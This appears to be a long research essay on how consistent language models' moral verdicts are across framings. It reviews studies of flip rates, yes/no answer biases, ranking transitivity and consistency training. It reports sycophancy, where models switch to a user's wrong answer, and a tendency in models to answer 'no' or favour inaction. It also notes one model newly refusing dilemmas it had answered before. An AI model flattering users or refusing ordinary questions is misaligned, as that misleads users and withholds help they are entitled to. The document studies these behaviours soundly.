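The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends a more radical view, that a person can rationally respond differently to two descriptions even when she knows they describe the same act. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks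 this can be rational because each description brings out real reasons that the other leaves in the background.

An opponent of Bermúdez can accept that both frames are needed to find the reasons and still deny that the final verdict should depend on the frame. Once Agamemnon has considered both descriptions, he has all the reasons in view and can take only one course of action. Bermúdez can answer that there may be no neutral description under which to weigh those reasons. If so, the sensible verdict may be that the conflict has no resolution, but a judge can give that verdict under either description. In any case, Bermúdez is defending someone who holds both frames in mind, so his argument doesn't justify a model's condemning the act in one session and approving it in another when it was given only one description each time.

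### Whether models respond to what moves people

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether models respond to the kinds of changes known to shift human judgment. They used 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers checked them by hand. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's kidnapped hostages is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. In the emotional variation, a recording plays the hostages' screams and pleas. In the relational variation, the hostages are "your family".

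The researchers asked each of 22 models about each version 60 times, with ten repetitions for every combination of three question formats and two answer orders. They averaged over the formats and orders so that the effects of these would not be mistaken for sensitivity to the story. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in the share choosing the rule-breaking action. The model figures come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations.

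| Variation | Open models | Closed models | People (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 11.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 (4 to 13) |
| Emotional | 5.8 | 7.7 | 10.5 (4 to 18) |
| Relational | 4.8 | 6.3 | 12.2 (5 to 19) |

Nearly all the models moved in the same direction as people, but Sauter and Schirmer conclude that models and people respond most to different things. Most models shifted furthest when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, while people shifted furthest when the text concerned someone close to them. The result for people is tentative because the three intervals overlap heavily and the respondents, mostly young Europeans, were told to follow their first intuition.

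How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether it shifted on the same dilemmas as they did. GPT-4o Mini matched the majority preference, or the lack of one, in 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched it in only 35%. Yet the small model's shifts correlated more strongly with people's shifts for the consequentialist variations (0.52, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o Mini) and the emotional variations (0.61, compared with 0.50). These differences are only suggestive, because each correlation is based on at most 20 dilemmas.

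Some of the details behind these shifts may be morally relevant, so the shifts should not be read as flip rates. Mentioning further crimes adds a consequence that the original hostage story leaves out, so a consequentialist should give it some weight. The screams may be evidence of how much the hostages are suffering, or they may only make a known fact more vivid. Whether "your family" should matter depends on whether people may favour their own relatives. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include morally irrelevant changes for comparison, so their results cannot show whether models respond to these features because they are morally relevant or would respond to almost any added detail.

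Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to adjust how sensitive one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is to family ties. They recorded its internal activations on the original dilemmas and on the variations, averaged the differences, and added or subtracted a multiple of that average while the model was answering. Subtracting enough of it reduced the shifts in the model's answers to zero and then reversed them, but lowered its scores on tests of other abilities by one to three percentage points. A developer may therefore be able to adjust how much a model responds to family ties, but still has to decide what level is appropriate. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need low sensitivity and a personal assistant more.

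### A judge unmoved by sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the lower court's decision fit precedent and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to the portrayal.

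GPT-4o followed the law and ignored sympathy, but the human judges had done the opposite. Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) found no detectable effect of precedent on the judges, while the rates at which they upheld the decisions against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendants' characteristics. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), 91 law students at elite US schools showed the same pattern as GPT-4o.

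Posner and Saran see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a judge who can depart from a rule can avoid a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge, since it decides like students, and few people think students judge better than professionals. This resemblance is weak evidence, because students may be worse judges for lack of experience with witnesses or procedure and still be right to ignore an appealing defendant. The judges' silence about the defendants also does not show whether they were right to be influenced by them. They may have been concealing a good reason that the law does not recognise, or may not have noticed the influence.

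It is also unclear whether judges generally behave this way, since the 31 judges were spread over four versions, with only about eight in each. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence of a sympathy effect. The finding about precedent has more support, since *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports no precedent effects among 299 judges from seven countries.

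Whether GPT-4o was impartial or blind depends on its task. A defendant's devotion to his sick mother has no bearing on whether he committed the crime. It might bear on his sentence, and it certainly bears on whether someone should help his family. So a developer needs a separate G for each kind of question. Both an impartial judge and a blind one ignore the mother when deciding guilt, but only the impartial judge considers her where she matters. A single appeal cannot distinguish the two, since both would give the same verdict whether or not the defendant was sympathetic.

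*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the chatbot Claude wrote and Posner and Saran (2025) lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o kept to precedent even when they told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. That may be rigidity, or it may be what a court should do with such an instruction. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, a published conversation about the experiment, Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, says she follows binding law even when she dislikes the result. Her dislike doesn't change the verdict, but she may note it in a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider.

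Giving the same verdict under different descriptions is easier to defend when the rules settle the answer. Posner described such an experiment in an April 2026 lecture, summarised by the University of Chicago Law School in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and occasionally made errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

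In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with various ideological profiles and collected about 432,000 decisions, varying the defendants' backgrounds and courtroom statements while keeping the facts of each case fixed. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own and harsher towards those with opposite backgrounds. Since the prompts assigned the profiles, the models may have been imitating biased jurors rather than giving their own verdicts. Still, a fair juror should ignore shared background because it has no bearing on guilt. Jurors should not ignore a defendant's statement in the same way, because it can include a justification that they ought to consider.

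### One judge, two flip rates

Suppose two judges consider the same 100 pairs of cases. In 60 pairs, only the wording differs. In the other 40, a death is a side effect in one case and a means to an end in the other. Both judges change their verdicts in 3 of the wording pairs, but Judge A also changes hers in 36 of the other pairs, while Judge B changes his in none of them.

A consequentialist tester puts both kinds of change in G, so he gives Judge A a flip rate of 39% and Judge B a flip rate of 3%. A tester who accepts double effect counts only the 60 wording pairs and gives both judges a flip rate of 5%. She may also think that Judge B missed an important distinction 40 times. The two testers would recommend different judges, even though they agree on what each judge answered.

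A developer can reduce the disagreement by limiting G to changes that are irrelevant on nearly every moral view, such as a different typeface, or wording that leaves the reader's beliefs about the facts unchanged. The resulting score depends on few moral assumptions, but it doesn't measure how the model handles omissions, side effects or family ties. Publishing a separate flip rate for each kind of change would let readers apply their own G. A single score for all of them depends on the developer's view of which changes are morally relevant, so a user who defers to the model because of that score is also relying on the developer's moral judgment.

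## How steady the moral verdicts of current models are

The second premise of the argument for deference is that developers can make a model framing-invariant. This premise needs an argument because researchers who tested models from 2023 to 2026 found that ordinary chatbots don't give the same moral verdict under every framing. How much their verdicts vary depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

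### The same question asked twice

Chatbots usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so a model can give different verdicts on the same question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two OpenAI models responded when asked for advice on the trolley problem and the footbridge case, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, answered yes 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o was the steadier model on the footbridge case, answering no in 89% of its replies and never yes, while o1-mini answered yes in 40.1%, answered no in 19.4% and refused to answer in 33.1%.

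These shares give the chance that two identical requests receive different kinds of reply. For GPT-4o, it is about 67% on the trolley problem and 20% on the footbridge case. For o1-mini, it is about 2% and 69%. Repeatability varies between cases as well as between models. A researcher who reworded the trolley problem for GPT-4o would therefore see many changed verdicts even if the wording had no effect. A model's flip rate is evidence of a framing effect only if it exceeds the rate at which the model's verdicts change when the text stays the same.

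### A pull towards "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample judged the same 22 cases as the models. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as when people have to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than people did, which is a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting.

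Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed this and found another bias. Suppose one user asks whether to leave a work call to help her roommate, and another asks whether to stay on the call. Anyone who thinks helping is right should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Most of the models leaned towards "no" on both, so their advice depended on the phrasing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in everyday cases adapted from Reddit, the average gap between phrasings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Cheung and colleagues conclude that people don't share the bias.

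Hardly anyone would defend a bias towards answering "no", but the omission bias is harder to classify as an error because moral theories disagree about acts and omissions. The models made altruistic choices about half the time when these required action, but 99.25% of the time when they required only carrying on as before. 404 Media gives the example of someone staying in a job they hate because it helps many people. Human participants made the altruistic choice about half the time in both cases. A defender of the distinction between acts and omissions would need to explain why it should matter so much when nobody is being killed.

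The last study traced both biases to the stage of training in which Llama 3.1's developers tuned it to behave as a chatbot. The model showed the biases after that stage but not before. A version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments didn't show them either.

How the options are printed can also affect the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models cannot be upheld. A tendency to answer "no" might likewise have more to do with the answer format than with morality.

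### Everyday quarrels told in different ways

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as changing the weather. Two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasive remark, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Four other models then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They could also decline to give a verdict.

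| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks | Three repeats not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The last column shows how often a model disagreed with itself over three runs on the original text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this rate as a noise floor and conclude that the flips from surface edits lie largely within it. That conclusion is a little generous to the models, because GPT-4.1's surface rate is nearly twice its floor, and because three runs have more chances to disagree than the single run that each edited post received. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a fourth run on the original text would differ from the majority of the first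 three only a third to two thirds as often as those three disagree. The comparable noise rate is therefore about 3% to 6% overall, so surface edits probably change a few verdicts in a hundred. However, one of the edits deleted a sentence, and some of the deleted sentences may have mattered.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Rewriting the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Part of this effect could be reasonable, since a listener may trust a neutral report of a quarrel more than an account from someone involved in it. But distrust of narrators can't explain why the other rewrite, which kept the narrator speaking and mainly dropped the forum's slang and conventions, flipped 21.3%.

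The persuasive remarks sometimes backfired. In one post, a man had asked his girlfriend whether she really wanted caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models thought no one was at fault. When he added that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. Other remarks included new information, such as an admission that the narrator had reacted this way before, so not every flip in that column is a mistake.

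Verdicts flipped most often on posts where the model's verdicts had already varied across repeated runs, and 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The rest changed only whether other people were to blame, for example from the narrator alone to everyone.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions and left the posts alone. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Across their full sample of 1,200 texts, two such ways of asking agreed only 67.6% of the time. They conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything in the story, but the comparison is uneven. Their sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, including "everyone" and "no one", which flip most easily. On the forum as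 a whole, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those are the steadiest.

In the most realistic version, the models received only the post, without instructions, as they would from someone typing in her troubles, and another model classified their replies. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies gave comfort or practical advice with no clear verdict. Human coders often disagreed about the exact category of a reply, but they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether it blamed the narrator. A model could therefore give steady verdicts in tests with fixed answer options and still blame people much less often when they consult it.

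### Rejecting both "should" and "should not"

A poor repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from a permanent disability. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models this dilemma and 13 others as statements to accept or reject. One version said that he should rob the store and another that he should not. If a judge always accepts exactly one of the two, her agreement rates satisfy

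agreement with "should" + agreement with "should not" − 1 = 0

For four small models that anyone can download, the result was −0.54. They accepted about 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements. Elkins and Chun count rejecting "he should not rob the store" as endorsing the robbery, so they report that endorsement rises from 24% to 77% under negation. A simpler description is that these models tend to answer "disagree" to both kinds of statement, which resembles the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

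A coherent judge can also reject both statements, for example by thinking that the repairman is permitted but not obliged to rob the store. Human coders read 198 of the responses and found this view in only one, so it explains little. They also found that agree-or-disagree answers were a poor guide to what the models supported. Of 102 responses scored as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it, and 25 of those argued against it in their written reasoning. By the coders' reading, support for the actions was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", a much smaller shift than the raw answers suggest.

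The commercial models look steadier on average than they do case by case. The sum above was only −0.08 for the US ones, but in the robbery case their counted endorsement rose from 40% under "should" to 98% under "should not". In the medical dilemmas, the commercial models' figure fell from 41% to 7%. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average, as they do when experimenters pool groups of people.

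Elkins and Chun also score each model by its largest swing across four framings, two of which mention saving the daughter as well as the robbery. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the swing was 0.18 for GPT-5.1, 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.86 for the least steady small models. Sampling noise cannot account for any of these figures. The two longer framings change more than a negation, so the score measures sensitivity to framing in general.

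### Taking a "no" apart

When a question ends "answer yes or no", a model may reply "no" too often because it favors the word itself, the option listed last, or a negative verdict. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separates these explanations by varying each feature on its own and in every combination, which he calls crossing. He used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues.

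His design begins by asking whether the model approves of an act and then whether it opposes it. A model with a firm view should say yes to one and no to the other, and an undecided model should say yes to each half the time. In both cases the two shares of "yes" add up to one. The simplest audit therefore uses the same sum as before:

contrast = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

A negative contrast means that a model answers "no" too often, but it doesn't show why. Huang next reverses the order of the options, so that the question ends "no or yes". If the model still prefers "no", the word's position does not fully explain the preference. He then asks the model to reply "A" for yes or "B" for no, and swaps the letters so that a preference for "A" cancels out. Any remaining bias is towards the affirmative or negative verdict itself.

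In the July 2026 version of the paper, Claude Haiku had a contrast of −0.86, of which −0.53 came from the word "no" and −0.33 from its position. When letters replaced the words, no leading model showed a bias towards either verdict. On this evidence, the word "no" and its position biased the models' answers, rather than any inclination to reject actions.

A later version covers ten models in 23 configurations and 1,353,104 requests, and it contains an exception. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning switched off, has a contrast of −0.08, so the simple audit would pass it. Crossing with neutral letters reveals a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. If the separate pulls simply add up, the others must come to about −0.50 in the yes-or-no format, so that

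+0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08

A model that was undecided on every case would then say "yes" 46% of the time to both questions and look almost perfectly balanced. Without the biases from the word and the position, it would give the affirmative answer 71% of the time. Flipping the question balances approval against opposition, but it cannot detect two biases that offset each other.

The +0.42 figure is less certain than the general point. Huang repeated the test with complementary questions about the two possible courses of action instead of swapping a single verb. The effect fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and no value was clearly different from zero. Luna may therefore have a problem with the words "approve" and "oppose" more than a general tendency to affirm.

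### Why easy cases hide the bias

Huang's framing effects are largest where a model is close to undecided. He describes them with the formula

P = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the probability that the model endorses an act. Its stance θ runs from −1, firmly against, to +1, firmly in favour. The framing shifts the stance up or down by m, and s sets how gradually the answer changes from "no" to "yes" as the stance rises. If m and s are both 0.2, a model with a stance of 0 has a 73% probability of endorsing the act under one framing and 27% under the other, a gap of 46 points. At a stance of 0.8, the probabilities are 99% and 95%, although the framing shifts the stance by the same amount.

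A developer could therefore make a susceptible model look steady by testing it on cases where it has a firm view. Huang found a real example in Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both had contrasts near zero, but only GPT-5.4-mini's score is good evidence of invariance, because that model was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still hardly moved. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fitted formula attributes its small average to two large, opposing biases.

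### A steadier stance without yes or no

The models were much steadier when Huang asked for a rating. He had them rate how acceptable an action was on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, swapped the ends of the scale, changed "acceptable" to "right", and asked about the alternative action. On a scale from −1 to +1, each model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between these forms. Stances on different dilemmas were spread over at least 1.35, so any one of the forms would have put the dilemmas in nearly the same order. Only about a tenth of the variation between forms was random noise.

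Huang also told the models to decide what they would do and say it in their own words. Of 23,035 responses, 97.5% committed to a course of action, and the two other models that read them never placed the same response on opposite sides. These free-text stances closely matched the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Much of the unsteadiness in yes-or-no tests therefore comes from forcing the models to answer in one word.

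Huang changed only the question at the end of the story, so this result doesn't cover changes to the story itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did rewrite the story, and a model that is stable in Huang's test can still change its verdict when the narrator changes. The models may also have seen these well-known dilemmas in training. Finally, Huang's free-text prompt demanded a decision, but when van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the post, many replies didn't contain one.

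### Rankings that change with the order

A steady judge can still be incoherent if she ranks wrongs in a circle, as in the earlier example of stealing, lying and promise-breaking, because no scale of wrongness fits such a ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity, the absence of such circles.

The researchers used short descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven principles, such as caring for people's physical safety, fairness and loyalty. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model judged which act was worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option as its first word rather than sampling answers, so chance played no part in the results.

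A set passed the weakest test if one ranking of the principles agreed with the model's more probable choice in every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets passed. A stricter test, which 8 sets passed, required a probability of at least 90% in the direction of that ranking in every pair. A third test, which 13 sets passed, allowed the model to switch between several rankings, as long as each was transitive. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weakest test in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in 6. No model passed any of the three tests in all 12 of its sets.

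The 36 passes are a better result than they seem, because a model choosing at random would pass only about once in 400 sets. There are 2,097,152 ways to settle 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. A set fails if even three principles form a circle, with the first chosen over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The choices clearly have some structure, but not enough to produce a consistent ranking every time.

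The order of presentation is the more serious problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Many of these changes may be small, since a swap of two adjacent items would count, but some were not. At one level of severity, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation when the acts came in one order and as the second least bad when the order was reversed.

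Transitive choices can result merely from the order in which a model reads the options. If a model always picks the act it reads first, and the principles always appear in the same order, its choices will form a perfect ranking, which would reverse if the order were reversed.

### Whether averaging finds a judgment or makes one

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weakest test and the one that allows several rankings. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad, much as most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets it came from.

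An invented example with three wrongs and two sets of answers shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability that the model picks the first-named wrong as the worse of the two.

| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm worse than cheating | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Cheating worse than disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Harm worse than disloyalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

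In Set 1 the model usually treats harm as worse than cheating, cheating as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than harm. In Set 2 it usually reverses all three judgments in this cycle. The average of the two sets ranks harm as worst, followed by cheating and then disloyalty, an order the model didn't follow in either set.

Averaging a model's answers across framings works when the framings shift the answers around a stable view. If a model picks harm as worse than cheating with probability 0.9 when harm comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, the average of 0.8 is a fair summary of both answers. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the average of 0.55 suggests that the model considers harm slightly worse, even though it picks cheating 80% of the time when harm comes second. Researchers should therefore check whether the model favors the same answer under each framing before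 trusting an average.

Huang's ratings pass this check, because one form is usually enough to recover the order of the dilemmas. The free-text responses, which he didn't use to compute the ratings, also agree with them. Wasson and colleagues' rankings mostly fail the check. Their case against averaging is weaker for the six levels of severity, because those sets describe different acts, and a sensible judge might rank serious violations differently from trivial ones. The failure counts fully for the two orders of presentation, because nothing relevant changes between them.

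An average also depends on the choice of framings. A developer who includes three "kill" wordings for every "save" wording will get a different stance from one who balances them. Unless the developer builds the averaging into the product, a user asks her question once and gets the answer to her own wording, so the stable stance that a researcher computes from 24 versions is of little use to her.

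### Which results may be out of date

| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 | 2023–2024 |
| *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* | GPT-4o, o1-mini | 2024 |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5-72B; with reasoning, o3-mini, Claude, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B | 2024–2025 |
| Elkins and Chun | Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning; Gemini 3 Flash; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2; Qwen3-8B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2; small versions of Phi-4, Granite 3.3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 | 2024–2025 |
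| Wasson and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 |
| Huang, later version | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash; Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2025–2026 |

The general lean towards "no" is the most outdated finding. In Huang's July version, it was close to zero for GPT-5.5 and both Gemini models and remained large only in the Claude models. Newer models aren't necessarily steadier, though. One of the newest models in his later panel had the strongest pull towards a verdict, and he found that neither generation nor size predicts which biases a model has. The flip rates for rewritten quarrels come from 2024 and 2025 models and may be too high or too low for later ones.

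Reasoning makes it harder to apply the older results to current models. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without reasoning because they needed the probability of the first word, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more transitive. In other studies, reasoning helped unevenly. Elkins and Chun found that Grok 4.1's swing fell from 0.47 to 0.20 when it reasoned. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the sample used to compare ways of asking. In Huang's tests, heavy reasoning nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for a position on the page, but its preference for a word remained. Luna's contrast stayed at about −0.08 while its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement that the simple audit would have missed.

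A result for a model can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two dilemmas about a vet that it had answered in an earlier round. A claim that a model's judgments are invariant would therefore need to include the test date as well as the model name.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A future model might pass all these tests and still reach verdicts that have little to do with the moral features of the cases. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them in response to the considerations that make them appropriate. Wasson and colleagues use this distinction to explain that if a model's choices in their test fit no ranking, it can't have reached them by weighing the wrongs against each other on a single scale.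 A model whose choices do fit a ranking may have weighed the wrongs, or it may have followed a habit that has nothing to do with morality.

A competent judge may not need a single ranking. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should be able to accommodate several sets of moral commitments, and a judge who does so may answer differently on different occasions. The test that permits switching between rankings allows for this, but only 13 of the 60 sets passed it. A judge who finds some wrongs impossible to compare would also have trouble, because the prompt required a choice.

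Current models may already give steady moral verdicts without being competent moral judges. Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes tests in which chatbots faced tragic trade-offs, where every option sacrifices something important. The chatbots always put human safety ahead of the environment, education and employment. David Kidd, interviewed by the university about the findings, was struck that they rated these choices as very difficult and then made the same one in almost every trial. A user who reads that a decision is very difficult may assume that the model deliberated over it, when it may only have applied a rule that safety comes first.

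A flip rate can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that weighs the options and a model that follows the rule would each give the same answer under every wording. Changing the stakes could distinguish them. If the danger shrinks from a likely death to a slight risk of a sprained ankle, while choosing safety still means closing a town's only school, a competent judge should at some point change her verdict. A model that still chooses safety is probably not weighing the options, even though its flip rate is zero.

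## How models are trained to ignore cues, and which errors survive

Chatbots change some of their moral verdicts when a question is framed differently. Developers can reduce this with consistency training, which uses a model's own answers to teach it to respond the same way with and without an added cue, such as the user's opinion. Researchers have tested the method mainly on factual questions, where they can use an answer key to check whether the steadier model is also right more often, and they have much less evidence from moral questions.

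### Training a model on its own answers

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested consistency training on multiple-choice questions such as "What is 2 + 2?", with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. One version, which James Chua and others had introduced, works on the model's outputs:

1. Ask the model the plain question and record its answer, say "B".
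2. Add a cue for another answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to answer "B" to the question with the cue.
4. Do the same for every question in the training set.

The adjustment in step 3 reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log P(recorded answer | question with cue)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to give the recorded answer despite the cue, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so if the model had answered "A" to the plain question, step 3 would train it to keep answering "A".

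The other version works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes a text:

loss = average of (activation with cue − activation without cue)²

The average covers all layers and the text after the cue, which is the same in both versions of the question. Training requires no recorded answer, because a model that computes nearly the same numbers for both versions will usually answer them alike. Irpan and colleagues first tested this without training, by copying a small model's activations from the plain question into its processing of the question with the cue. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

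Neither version requires anyone to write example answers. The current model generates the training data, so it doesn't learn habits from a weaker predecessor or an outdated set of guidelines.

### Results on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. Irpan and colleagues trained four of Google's open Gemma models and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on science and reasoning questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

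Both versions made the models choose the user's wrong answer less often, and they worked about equally well. Output training did not reduce accuracy on the plain questions, and on the two largest Gemma models it raised accuracy by about two standard errors. Activation training also produced some accuracy gains, even though it never uses an answer. Irpan and colleagues suggest that ignoring irrelevant text may help a model attend to the relevant text, or that the models may have become better at multiple-choice questions. Results were generally worse when the training targets were answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

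These are good results for factual questions that a model already answers well. But Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training only makes existing good behaviours more robust and doesn't teach new ones. They also tested only cues that named a wrong answer, so ignoring the cue could never lead the model away from a correct answer.

### How the training preserves errors

Suppose Maria learns that her neighbour leaves his frail father alone all day without food. She asks a model whether she should call social services, and the answer is no. The answer is still no if she adds "I think I should keep out of it", but it changes to yes if she adds "I think I should call". If calling is right, the model is wrong under two of the three framings. Consistency training records the model's answer to the question with no opinion added and trains the model to give that answer under every framing,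 which makes it wrong under all three.

A model that favours inaction, as several did in the study by Cheung and colleagues, would repeat this mistake across many cases. Suppose there are 100 cases in which someone can step in or leave things alone, and stepping in is right in 60 of them. When asked plainly, the model recommends stepping in for only 20 of those 60 and leaving things alone in the other 80 cases, so it makes 40 mistakes, all in favour of inaction. If a user's opinion contradicts its plain answer, the model switches to the user's side half the time.

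| Question | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 40 |
| With a correct opinion added | 20 | 40 |
| With a mistaken opinion added | 70 | 40 |

Before training, a correct opinion from the user corrects half of the model's 40 wrong verdicts. A mistaken opinion leaves those 40 wrong and makes half of the 60 right verdicts wrong too. After training, the model makes the same 40 mistakes whatever the user thinks.

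The general rule is short. Let a be the share of cases the model gets right when asked plainly, s the chance that it switches when an opinion contradicts it, and c the share of users' opinions that are correct. Assume that c is the same whether or not the model is right, and that the model is as likely to switch towards the truth as away from it. Opinions then correct a share (1 − a)cs of the verdicts and spoil a share a(1 − c)s, which gives

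error with opinions = (1 − a) + s(a − c)

Perfect consistency training sets s to zero and leaves a unchanged, so the error becomes 1 − a. The training reduces error if the model is right more often than its users (a > c), and increases it if the users are right more often. In the example, a is 0.6, so the training would reduce error for users who are right half the time and increase it for users who are right 80% of the time.

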